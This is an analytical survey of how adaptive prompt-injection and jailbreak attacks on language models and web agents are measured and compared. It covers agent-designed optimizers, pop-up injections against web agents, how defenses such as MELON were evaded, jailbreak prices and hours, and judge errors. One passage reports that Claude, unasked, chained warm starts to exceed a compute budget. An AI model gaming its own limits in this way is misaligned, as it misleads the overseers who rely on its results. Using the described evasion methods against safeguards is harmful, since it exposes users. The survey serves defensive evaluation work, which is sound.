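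For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the earlier methods with Optuna, a program that tries different settings automatically. On Qwen, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41, and the agent's best algorithm reached 0.12. The advantage was smaller on new targets, where the average loss over five models was 2.51 for the best tuned method and 1.85 for the agent's. On Llama-2, a tuned version of ordinary GCG beat the agent's best algorithm, with a loss of 3.05 compared with 4.49.

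The researchers then used the algorithms to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, which none of the agents had worked on. The task was again to make the model print "Hacked", this time on 50 AlpacaFarm prompts with 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack. At 100 tokens per pass, that is enough for about 71,000 forward passes, less than a third of a standard GCG run. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50 prompts, and the best of the tuned earlier methods succeeded on 41 (82%).

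Most of the evidence against the robustness claim therefore came from existing methods, while the agents' designs account for the last nine prompts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that ready-made injection templates had succeeded at or near 0% of the time against the same model on other benchmarks.

*Claudini* presents this research as an automated form of adaptive attack, but the Meta-SecAlign result doesn't fit that description, because the agents designed their algorithms on unrelated models and never saw the defense. In a second experiment, which fits better, the agent worked directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. Its best algorithm got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best earlier method, which apparently didn't have the same tuning.

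The agents depended heavily on published work. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on Qwen rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03 without the library. Most of the successful algorithms combined parts of earlier ones and adjusted their settings. Every published attack, even one that is not the best, therefore makes the next one easier to design.

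The FLOP budget for each attack excludes the compute used to design the algorithm. If each of the roughly 100 experiments used the full 10¹⁷ FLOPs on each of its five targets, the design took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, plus whatever the agent used. That equals the budget for attacking all 50 Meta-SecAlign prompts, so including it would double the compute per prompt. The comparison is still fair to the earlier methods, since tuning them took 2,500 trials. The researchers also released the algorithms, so later attackers can skip the design work.

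The agents also found ways around the compute budget. In one of the GPT-OSS-Safeguard runs, after about 95 versions, Claude began starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. Each search stayed within its FLOP limit, but together they used far more compute than the limit allowed. The reported loss fell sharply, yet the results on new requests didn't improve. Any warm start creates the same accounting problem when the compute used to find the starting point isn't counted, but in this case Claude introduced the warm start without being asked.

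### Web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for AI agents that browse websites. The attacker shows the agent an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired. Its button leads to a malicious page or download whose address isn't visible on the screen. The attack succeeds if the agent types into a fake login form, grants a permission or downloads the file. In the adaptive version, a language model is given information about how the defense works and rewrites the pop-up after each failure, for up to ten rounds.

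Against agents that see only a screenshot, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average, compared with about 78% for fixed pop-ups across all the defenses. Against agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields, the averages were 91.99% and about 81%. Adaptation therefore added only about 14 and 11 points, because most of the defenses barely reduced the success of the fixed pop-ups. Without any defense, the fixed pop-ups succeeded 92.0% of the time against the screenshot-only agents and 89.3% against the others.

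Most of the increase came from three defenses. Success against SnapGuard, which looks for unusual features in the screenshot, rose from 24.3% and 15.9% with fixed pop-ups to 78.3% and 80.6% with adaptive ones. SnapGuard flagged most pages for the second type of agent because the pages' plain borders made the image look too simple, so the low rates had little to do with recognizing attacks. On agents that see only a screenshot, success also rose from 60.9% to 88.3% against DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, and from 36.9% to 69.8% against ICD, which gives the agent examples of attacks to avoid.

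Several of these defenses had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an earlier benchmark, where the pop-ups stated their malicious purpose openly. Hiding that purpose was enough to defeat most of the defenses, and knowing how they worked helped the attacker little. The agent in the main test was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have been better at detecting the hidden purpose.

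### Defenses that held

A few defenses have survived an adaptive test, though usually one that their own developers designed. The best results come from defenses that don't rely on the model to recognize an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive agent that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually broke. A filter in the surrounding software, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code can do this reliably when the developer knows in advance what must stay secret, but it can't easily filter out something as loosely defined as harmful advice.

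Other designs restrict what an agent can do. In CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. But many tasks require the agent to react to what it reads. In the *AttriGuard* (2026) tests on Gemini 2.5, CaMeL stopped every fixed attack but completed only 38% of ordinary tasks.

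AttriGuard completed 67% of tasks and also stopped every fixed attack. Before each action, it runs the agent again on a copy of the data from which another model has removed anything that reads like an instruction, and it blocks the action if the second run doesn't produce it too. Its developers attacked it and other defenses with a search similar to that of Nasr and colleagues. The attack's success rate against AttriGuard didn't rise when they increased the budget from 200 to 500 queries. This is close to a test under equal effort, and Nasr and colleagues' search had broken most of the twelve defenses with far fewer queries. But nobody outside the team has reported trying to break AttriGuard.

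Adversarial training has also produced a promising result for language models. *CoER* (2026) trains a defense together with its attacker, so that each improves in response to the other. After the defense was frozen and the attacker was trained further, the attacker succeeded on at most 0.59% of 1,187 cases. This further training began with an attacker that the defense had already learned to beat, which may be a poor starting point. A different type of attack would be a harder test.

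A low success rate for an adaptive attack can also mean that the attack was weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, a defense that runs outside the model, let through 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well, because they can always use the standard attack. The paper cautions that the result may be due to testing a single handwritten adaptive attack on one weak model.

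### Why the original tests failed

The original tests had five kinds of weakness. For each, the table gives the comparison that comes closest to changing only one thing.

| Weakness of the original test | Closest comparison | Result | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | Agent swarms with 150 queries or the full budget | Attack success rises from 13% to 34% | Agents share notes, so later queries are better informed |
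| Poor starting point | SecAlign on Llama-3, cold start or through checkpoints, same step limit | 12% and 88% | Some cold searches stopped early |
| Weak optimizer | Meta-SecAlign-70B, tuned earlier method or agent-designed one, same FLOPs | 82% and 100% | Design work outside the budget |
| No adaptation | Search against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, without and with knowledge of how it works | 76% and 95% | Variation between runs |
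| Different judge | One suffix generator's results on Llama-3-8B under three judges | 1%, 34% and 71% | The generator trained on the most lenient judge |

The last row comes from an attack on an undefended model. None of the retests above shows that a robustness claim failed only because the judge changed, although a change of goal may have contributed in the agent-swarm tests.

The MELON result separates the effect of searching for an attack from the effect of knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request, and if the agent still takes the same action, it concludes that the data contained an injection. The fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that tried many texts and learned from the responses reached 76% without knowing how MELON works, which was most of the total increase. With that knowledge, the search soon found texts that gave different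 instructions in the two runs, and its success rate rose another 19 points.

The rest of the results from Nasr and colleagues can't be divided up this way, because the researchers replaced a fixed text with a search that had a capable language model, hundreds of queries and feedback from the defense, including a filter's confidence score. The small number of queries suggests that compute mattered least, but only a search without the feedback could show how much the feedback helped. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also finds, with other attacks, that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones against every type of defense it covers, but that finding doesn't explain the increase.

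The web-agent benchmark has the same limitation, because the adaptive attacker could try up to ten pop-ups per page and keep the best, while the fixed attack had one. Zhang and colleagues did run the selected pop-up three more times, so its success wasn't only a lucky run. But ten random rewrites, made without feedback, might have included one that got past SnapGuard. A control with random rewrites would show how much of the 65-point increase came from adapting to the defense.

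### Does the worst case matter?

Defenders can object that these retests hold them to an unreasonable standard, because security is usually a matter of cost. Makers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled person with tools, and a safe is useful even if it can be opened eventually. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. A defense that cuts *p* to a tenth makes each success ten times as expensive, and attackers who expect to gain less than this new cost will give up or look for an easier target.

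The attackers in these studies are also unusual. Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they could see the defended system's response to every attempt. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually doesn't learn what the victim's assistant did with it, and may get only one try. A fixed attack's success rate may predict that attacker's chances better than the result of an 800-query search. Attacks such as those in *Claudini* need the model's weights, and a provider can notice and block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

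Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's compute. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of GPUs can do that computation in a day. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key, so the defender can put that attack out of reach with very little extra work. None of the defenses in these retests came with evidence that the attacker's work would grow this way.

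The more practical reply is that attacks get easier to carry out. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, as when the agent-designed methods broke more prompts with the same FLOPs. Automation removes the need for an expert, as in the web-agent benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model did all the rewriting. And once someone shares an attack, others can reuse it with almost no effort. When Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups optimized against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others behind the same defenses, the pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. An attacker who gets only one try against the victim can therefore practice on a private copy first.

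Attacking a model can also get harder over time. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most research teams keep the code of their adaptive attacks private, for fear of misuse, and that almost none of those attacks can be reproduced when a new model comes out. The one open attack they could run, Siren, had a very low success rate even on the previous generation of models. A company that runs its own model can replace it or add a filter, and the attacker has to start again. The developer of an open model can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded, so attacking those copies can only get easier.

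How much the worst case matters also depends on the harm a successful attack can do. If each success sends one spam email, the relevant measure is the average cost per success, and a defense that stops nine attackers in ten is worth having. Stopping the typical attacker is not enough when one success could help someone build a weapon, because the most capable attacker needs to succeed only once.

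The argument about attack cost is sound, but it doesn't support most of the claims that these studies overturned. A near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks doesn't show how much more effort would have broken the defense. For seven of the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took between 14 and 46 queries. The developers could have measured that themselves and then argued that it was enough to deter the attackers they had in mind.

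## What it costs to jailbreak deployed systems

Outsiders usually can't count the FLOPs of an attack on a commercial model, and they have to get past more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the safety testing of the company's three July 2026 models, describes several layers of safeguards. One set of classifiers flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model reads those messages and can block the response. On two of the three models, another classifier monitors the activations as the model writes and can pause the response for a check. OpenAI also expects refusals and account bans to slow attackers. Testers of such systems therefore measure how many hours of skilled work, how many queries and how much money an outsider would need.

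### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models, often in partnership with their developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares two models released six months apart. A skilled tester needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

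The Institute counted an attack as successful if it achieved "a high rate of model compliance" with requests the model had been trained to refuse. It gives no numerical threshold, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

The two times also measure different things. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), head of the Institute's red team (testers who play the attacker), explains that the 10-minute attack was a public one the team already knew. On the second model, the team had to invent a new attack. So the 10 minutes were mostly spent reusing a known attack, while the 7 hours include discovering one. If nobody had published the first attack, the first model might have taken hours too. Needing a new attack for the newer model is real progress, but the factor of 40 is a poor measure of it, and Davies himself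 calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric".

The figure also depends heavily on the kind of request. Davies reports that one model, whose developer had concentrated its defenses on biology, took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A different company or topic can thus change the time almost as much as the six months between the two models did.

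Expert hours don't include automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request. Two attacks that take the same number of expert hours can therefore use very different numbers of queries. The testers also get better. By late 2025 the team had been doing this for two years, and Davies says its attacks became more sophisticated whenever the defenses improved. A new model that takes as long to break as an old one did may well be more robust, because it faced a more experienced team with better tools.

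In 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, as The Decoder reports, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. These six hours can't be compared with the earlier seven because the topic was different. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks.

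### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models from four companies with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They gathered 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers ran the same 1,500 attacks on every model, without tailoring them to any particular model.

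To save money, the researchers tested each attack in stages. An attack first had to get harmful answers to at least half of 8 requests on a topic, then to at least half of 24 others. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

In the random search, 63 attacks were universal on at least one topic against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks the tester chose also failed against those two, but 385 of the 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. At those rates, someone trying random combinations would need about 16 on average to find one that works on Grok, or 56 for Gemini. Someone with the tester's experience would need one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini. This calculation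 puts no price on the tester's years of practice, and a price based on random search is a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker would pay.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of jailbreaking Grok at $58 and Gemini at under $300. Gemini's price was $278. Each price appears to be the total spent on that model in the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The prices cover what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would pay in fees to use the target model, but not the work of collecting the 67 building blocks, writing the software or preparing the test requests.

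Timm and colleagues also made a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak on a particular topic. In simplified form, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} \approx c \cdot q \cdot \frac{1}{s}$$

where *c* is the price of one query, *q* is the average number of queries spent on each candidate attack, and *s* is the share of candidates that turn out to be universal. An attacker who wants to be sure of an attack has to try it on 103 requests. A frugal attacker first screens each candidate on 8 and drops most of them there.

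| Topic | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

By this estimate, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 on every topic. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for jailbreaking Grok on cyberattacks, which makes cyber Grok's weakest topic, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four topics with a price. Such differences arise partly because the elaborate estimate raises the price when the successful attacks resemble each other. That correction is questionable, because an attacker who tries candidates in random order needs the same number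 of tries on average whether or not the successful ones are alike. Timm and colleagues varied most of their other assumptions and found that the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models didn't. They recommend using the prices to compare the relative cost of jailbreaking each model for attackers who lack the toolkit.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so the announcement is wrong to say that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. But the biology result may be partly due to errors by the automatic judge. People checked 600 responses and found that the judge had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed the same share for every attack, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate can't be that uniform, since ten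 of the tester's attacks did pass for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the search's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that none exists for biology than it would be for the other topics.

Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros on Claude and GPT. The same check included 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the researchers counted no jailbreaks among them after a second review.

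### What it means that two models held

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues put the cost of a jailbreak at more than $14,200 on every topic. This figure is a statistical lower limit based on the rule of three: if 1,000 random candidates all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker would therefore need to try at least 333 candidates, on average, to find one that works.

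The $14,200 figure is hard to reconcile with the method. It is the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, although screening made jailbreaks five to eleven times cheaper wherever the researchers found any. With screening, nearly every candidate on a robust model should drop out after 8 queries instead of 103, which would lower the limit to about $1,100 if nothing else changed. The same $14,200 also appears for biology on Grok, yet the entire random search on that model, across all five topics, cost only about $3,650 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each). The two robust models clearly did better than the others, but the reported gap of more than a hundredfold may be several times too large.

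The limit also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are the most likely to succeed on well-defended models, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, which used 7,826 harmful requests, found that Anthropic's models stopped nearly all fixed attempts to disguise a request and that most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's test excluded an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

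Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but the Institute had developed one in six hours a few months earlier. OpenAI's updates may have fixed that weakness by the time FAR.AI ran its test. Even so, at an assumed rate of $200 an hour for a skilled tester, six hours of work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives for the model's successor.

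Five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, its chief executive and a co-author published *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models with a known universal jailbreak. They say the attack got the model to help with cyberattacks. They may mean one that the Institute found before the model's release. Either way, a model can resist all 1,500 attacks even though someone else has jailbroken it.

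Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. The jailbreak was limited to a narrow cyber topic, so it wouldn't have counted as universal in FAR.AI's test. Anthropic has disputed another researcher's claim to have broken the model. Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek that, according to the company, some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. Whether an answer goes beyond such information is a reasonable test of its danger, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade these reports themselves and have an interest in playing them down.

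### Attempts in developers' own tests

Developers report prompt injection results in their system cards, and these results depend on whether the attacker adapts and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI tests its models on known attacks hidden in tool outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the attacks that came through connected apps and 91% of stronger ones aimed at web search and function calls, up from 42% for GPT-5.1. These attacks are fixed, so the improvement could partly reflect training against the same kinds of attack.

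In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained in competition with defending models. GPT-Red does adapt, and OpenAI reports its average success rate per attempt. Even when that average is low, an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. For example, the success rate of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from under 5% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred.

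For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report how the worst result changes as the attacker's budget grows. The attacker uses conversations based on the company's own red-teaming and can probe, adapt and escalate. OpenAI runs this test on the model without the surrounding classifiers, so it doesn't show what an attack on the real service would take. The company warns that the results vary more at high budgets, where a single error by the judge can change the worst result. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will probably record at least one failure in 100 attempts, even for a model that never fails.

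Outsiders have found similar gaps. Cisco compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Longer conversations raised the attack success rate from 2.2% to 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, but they did worse than single messages against three versions of Amazon's Nova. *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a month-long public contest in which people made about 2 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 3% succeeded, which came to 60,000 violations, including at least one by every agent.

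OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is over $1 million. The Institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks before the release, so even a very large search of one kind doesn't guarantee that a skilled person searching differently will find nothing. OpenAI was changing its safeguards during this time, though, so the automated search and the testers may not have targeted the same system.

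### What bounties reveal about effort

In 2025 Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of new classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If finding one had taken seven hours, as it did on the Institute's second model, the full reward would have paid more than $3,500 an hour. A rate that high suggests that either few people have the necessary skill or the classifiers were much harder to beat than that model.

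Anthropic's researchers had earlier described the testing of such classifiers as lasting "thousands of hours". That total isn't comparable to the Institute's seven hours, because it adds up the time of everyone who tried, including people with little chance of success. A hundred beginners who each fail for ten hours add 1,000 hours to the total, but we may learn less about the system from them than from one expert who fails for fifty.

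The size of a bounty is also a poor guide to what an attack is worth to the person who finds it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for these weapons require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all their findings, which some skilled people may refuse to do. An unclaimed bounty may therefore mean that the system is robust or that the terms are unattractive.

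### Finding an attack and using it

The hours and prices above are mainly the fixed cost of finding an attack, which many users can share. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and each user of the jailbreak spends another $2 on queries. The table shows the cost per user if they split the search cost equally, and how it changes if the developer doubles the search cost or if it bans every user's account and a replacement costs $20.

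| Users before a fix | Cost per user | With a $20,000 search | With a $20 ban per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,002 | $20,002 | $10,022 |
| 50 | $202 | $402 | $222 |
| 1,000 | $12 | $22 | $32 |

A more expensive search deters someone who wants to use the jailbreak once. When 1,000 people use the same jailbreak, bans raise the cost per user more than doubling the price of the search does, and a quick fix raises it more than either. If the developer fixes the weakness after 50 users instead of 1,000, the cost per user rises from $12 to $202.

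Developers can fix a jailbreak quickly only if they learn of it. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. An attack on one system may also work on another. In the agent contest, 15% to 50% of attacks carried over, depending on the model.

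An attacker without a universal jailbreak has more work to do because they have to keep finding new jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a task takes 50 exchanges and each jailbreak attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker can retry the failed exchange, the task takes about 56 attempts on average, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of exchanges. If every failure forces the attacker to start over, for example because of a ban, the task takes about 1,930 attempts on average. The exponential growth comes from losing all earlier progress, so an attacker who can save intermediate results and continue from a new account avoids most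 of it.

Bans and fixes don't work on models whose weights anyone can download. FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test* that once someone shares a working attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, others can use it indefinitely. In the example above, any number of people could then use the attack, and each one's share of the $10,000 would shrink toward zero as more did.

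## What a report should state about attack effort

FAR.AI measures the difficulty of a jailbreak in dollars, and the UK AI Security Institute measures it in hours. Nobody can convert one into the other, because the dollar figure excludes people's time and the hour figure excludes queries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, even though the rates are all percentages.

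### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for all patients with the disease. They set two conditions for comparing such estimates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, a drug isn't necessarily better because its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must be a good estimate of its own probability. It won't be if the judge makes many mistakes or the "harmful" requests are harmless.

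Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) broke the first condition when they compared GCG with their own method, which jailbreaks a model only by changing how it samples tokens. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. But their method drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single response after 500 steps. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. GCG had an advantage too, because its 500 steps use far more computation than generating 392 responses.

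Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the number of responses mattered by sending 100 of the same requests to two sizes of Llama-2. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The settings varied in temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, among other things. The ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures when they counted one response per request. It rose with temperature when they counted a request as broken if any of the 49 responses succeeded.

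The average did not show how the spread of success across requests changed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that at higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests had some chance of success, which is what matters over 49 responses.

They therefore recommend that anyone who reports the best of many attempts also report the result of just resending the plain request. Resending had an ASR of 83% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, with 50 responses per request at a very high temperature. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 attempts each, and the best of them reached 88%, though with a different judge.

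The 83% is a useful baseline but a poor measure of danger, because many of the 160 requests, which come from Chu's study, are harmless. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten requests are supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where an answer clearly would.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't make their ASRs comparable either. If a judge flags a share *r* of harmful responses and a share *f* of harmless ones, and the true success rate is α, the expected ASR is

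$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. The judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from one model and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. For the other model, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a GPT judge.

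### How a judge's errors add up over many attempts

False positives matter more when the attacker tries repeatedly. If a model never gives a harmful answer to a request, but the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of its responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide realistic values for *f* in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They ran GCG on the 520 AdvBench requests against two Llama models. One of the researchers labeled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 harmful. They also ran eight automatic judges on the same responses. The second column below comes from their counts, and the other two are calculated with the formula.

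| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | False alarm within 10 attempts | False alarm within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |
| Phrase rule | 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |

An evaluator who makes 100 attempts per request could report an attack success rate of 45% for a model that never gave a harmful answer, even with the HarmBench classifier, which produced the fewest false alarms of these four.

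The true figure would probably be lower because false alarms aren't independent. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3, and the phrase rule identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A judge that reacts to the word "bomb" will flag the same requests repeatedly, so its errors add up more slowly than in the table.

The phrase rule's 2.7% error rate is also much lower than the 23% that Chao and colleagues measured. Most of the responses in Wan and colleagues' test were ordinary refusals, which the rule handles well. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's error rate on responses from the attack and model being tested, rather than take it from another paper.

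Missed jailbreaks usually matter less as attempts accumulate, because each new success is another chance for the judge to detect one. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses. At that miss rate, a request that succeeds 5% of the time has a measured success rate of 2.8% for one attempt, but for 100 attempts the measured rate is 94% instead of 99%. The exception is a judge that misses a whole category. Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news, and more attempts might not help with those.

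The simplest remedy is to have a person check every flagged response and continue the attack if the flag was wrong. This takes little work on a robust model, since few responses get flagged.

### What official documents and benchmarks require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to disclose attack effort. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume companies that follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

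The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release it. The report has to explain how evaluators drew out the model's capabilities and scored the results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had, including computing budgets, staff and time. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse the model.

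These rules cover the effort available to testers better than the effort a successful attack took. A company could report that five people had a month to test the model without saying whether they broke it on the first day. The public also learns less than the AI Office does, because companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough. The Institute also encourages developers to fill in a template that turns these steps into questions.

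*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the Institute wrote with several collaborators, has a more specific proposal. The developer plots a curve for each tester showing how many harmful requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer then adjusts the curves for defenses tested separately, such as account bans, and combines them into one trend. The result goes into a model that estimates how far the safeguards would discourage real attackers, as the Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains. This format is good because it shows effort and success together, but no one is required to use it.

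In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacks succeeded more often when testers put in more effort. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the strongest new attack, which testers had developed for that model on other tasks, succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test with five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI concludes only that repeated attempts "may yield" more realistic results. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, goes a little further. It recommends standardized reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards, with a separate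 assessment for each major way a company offers the model.

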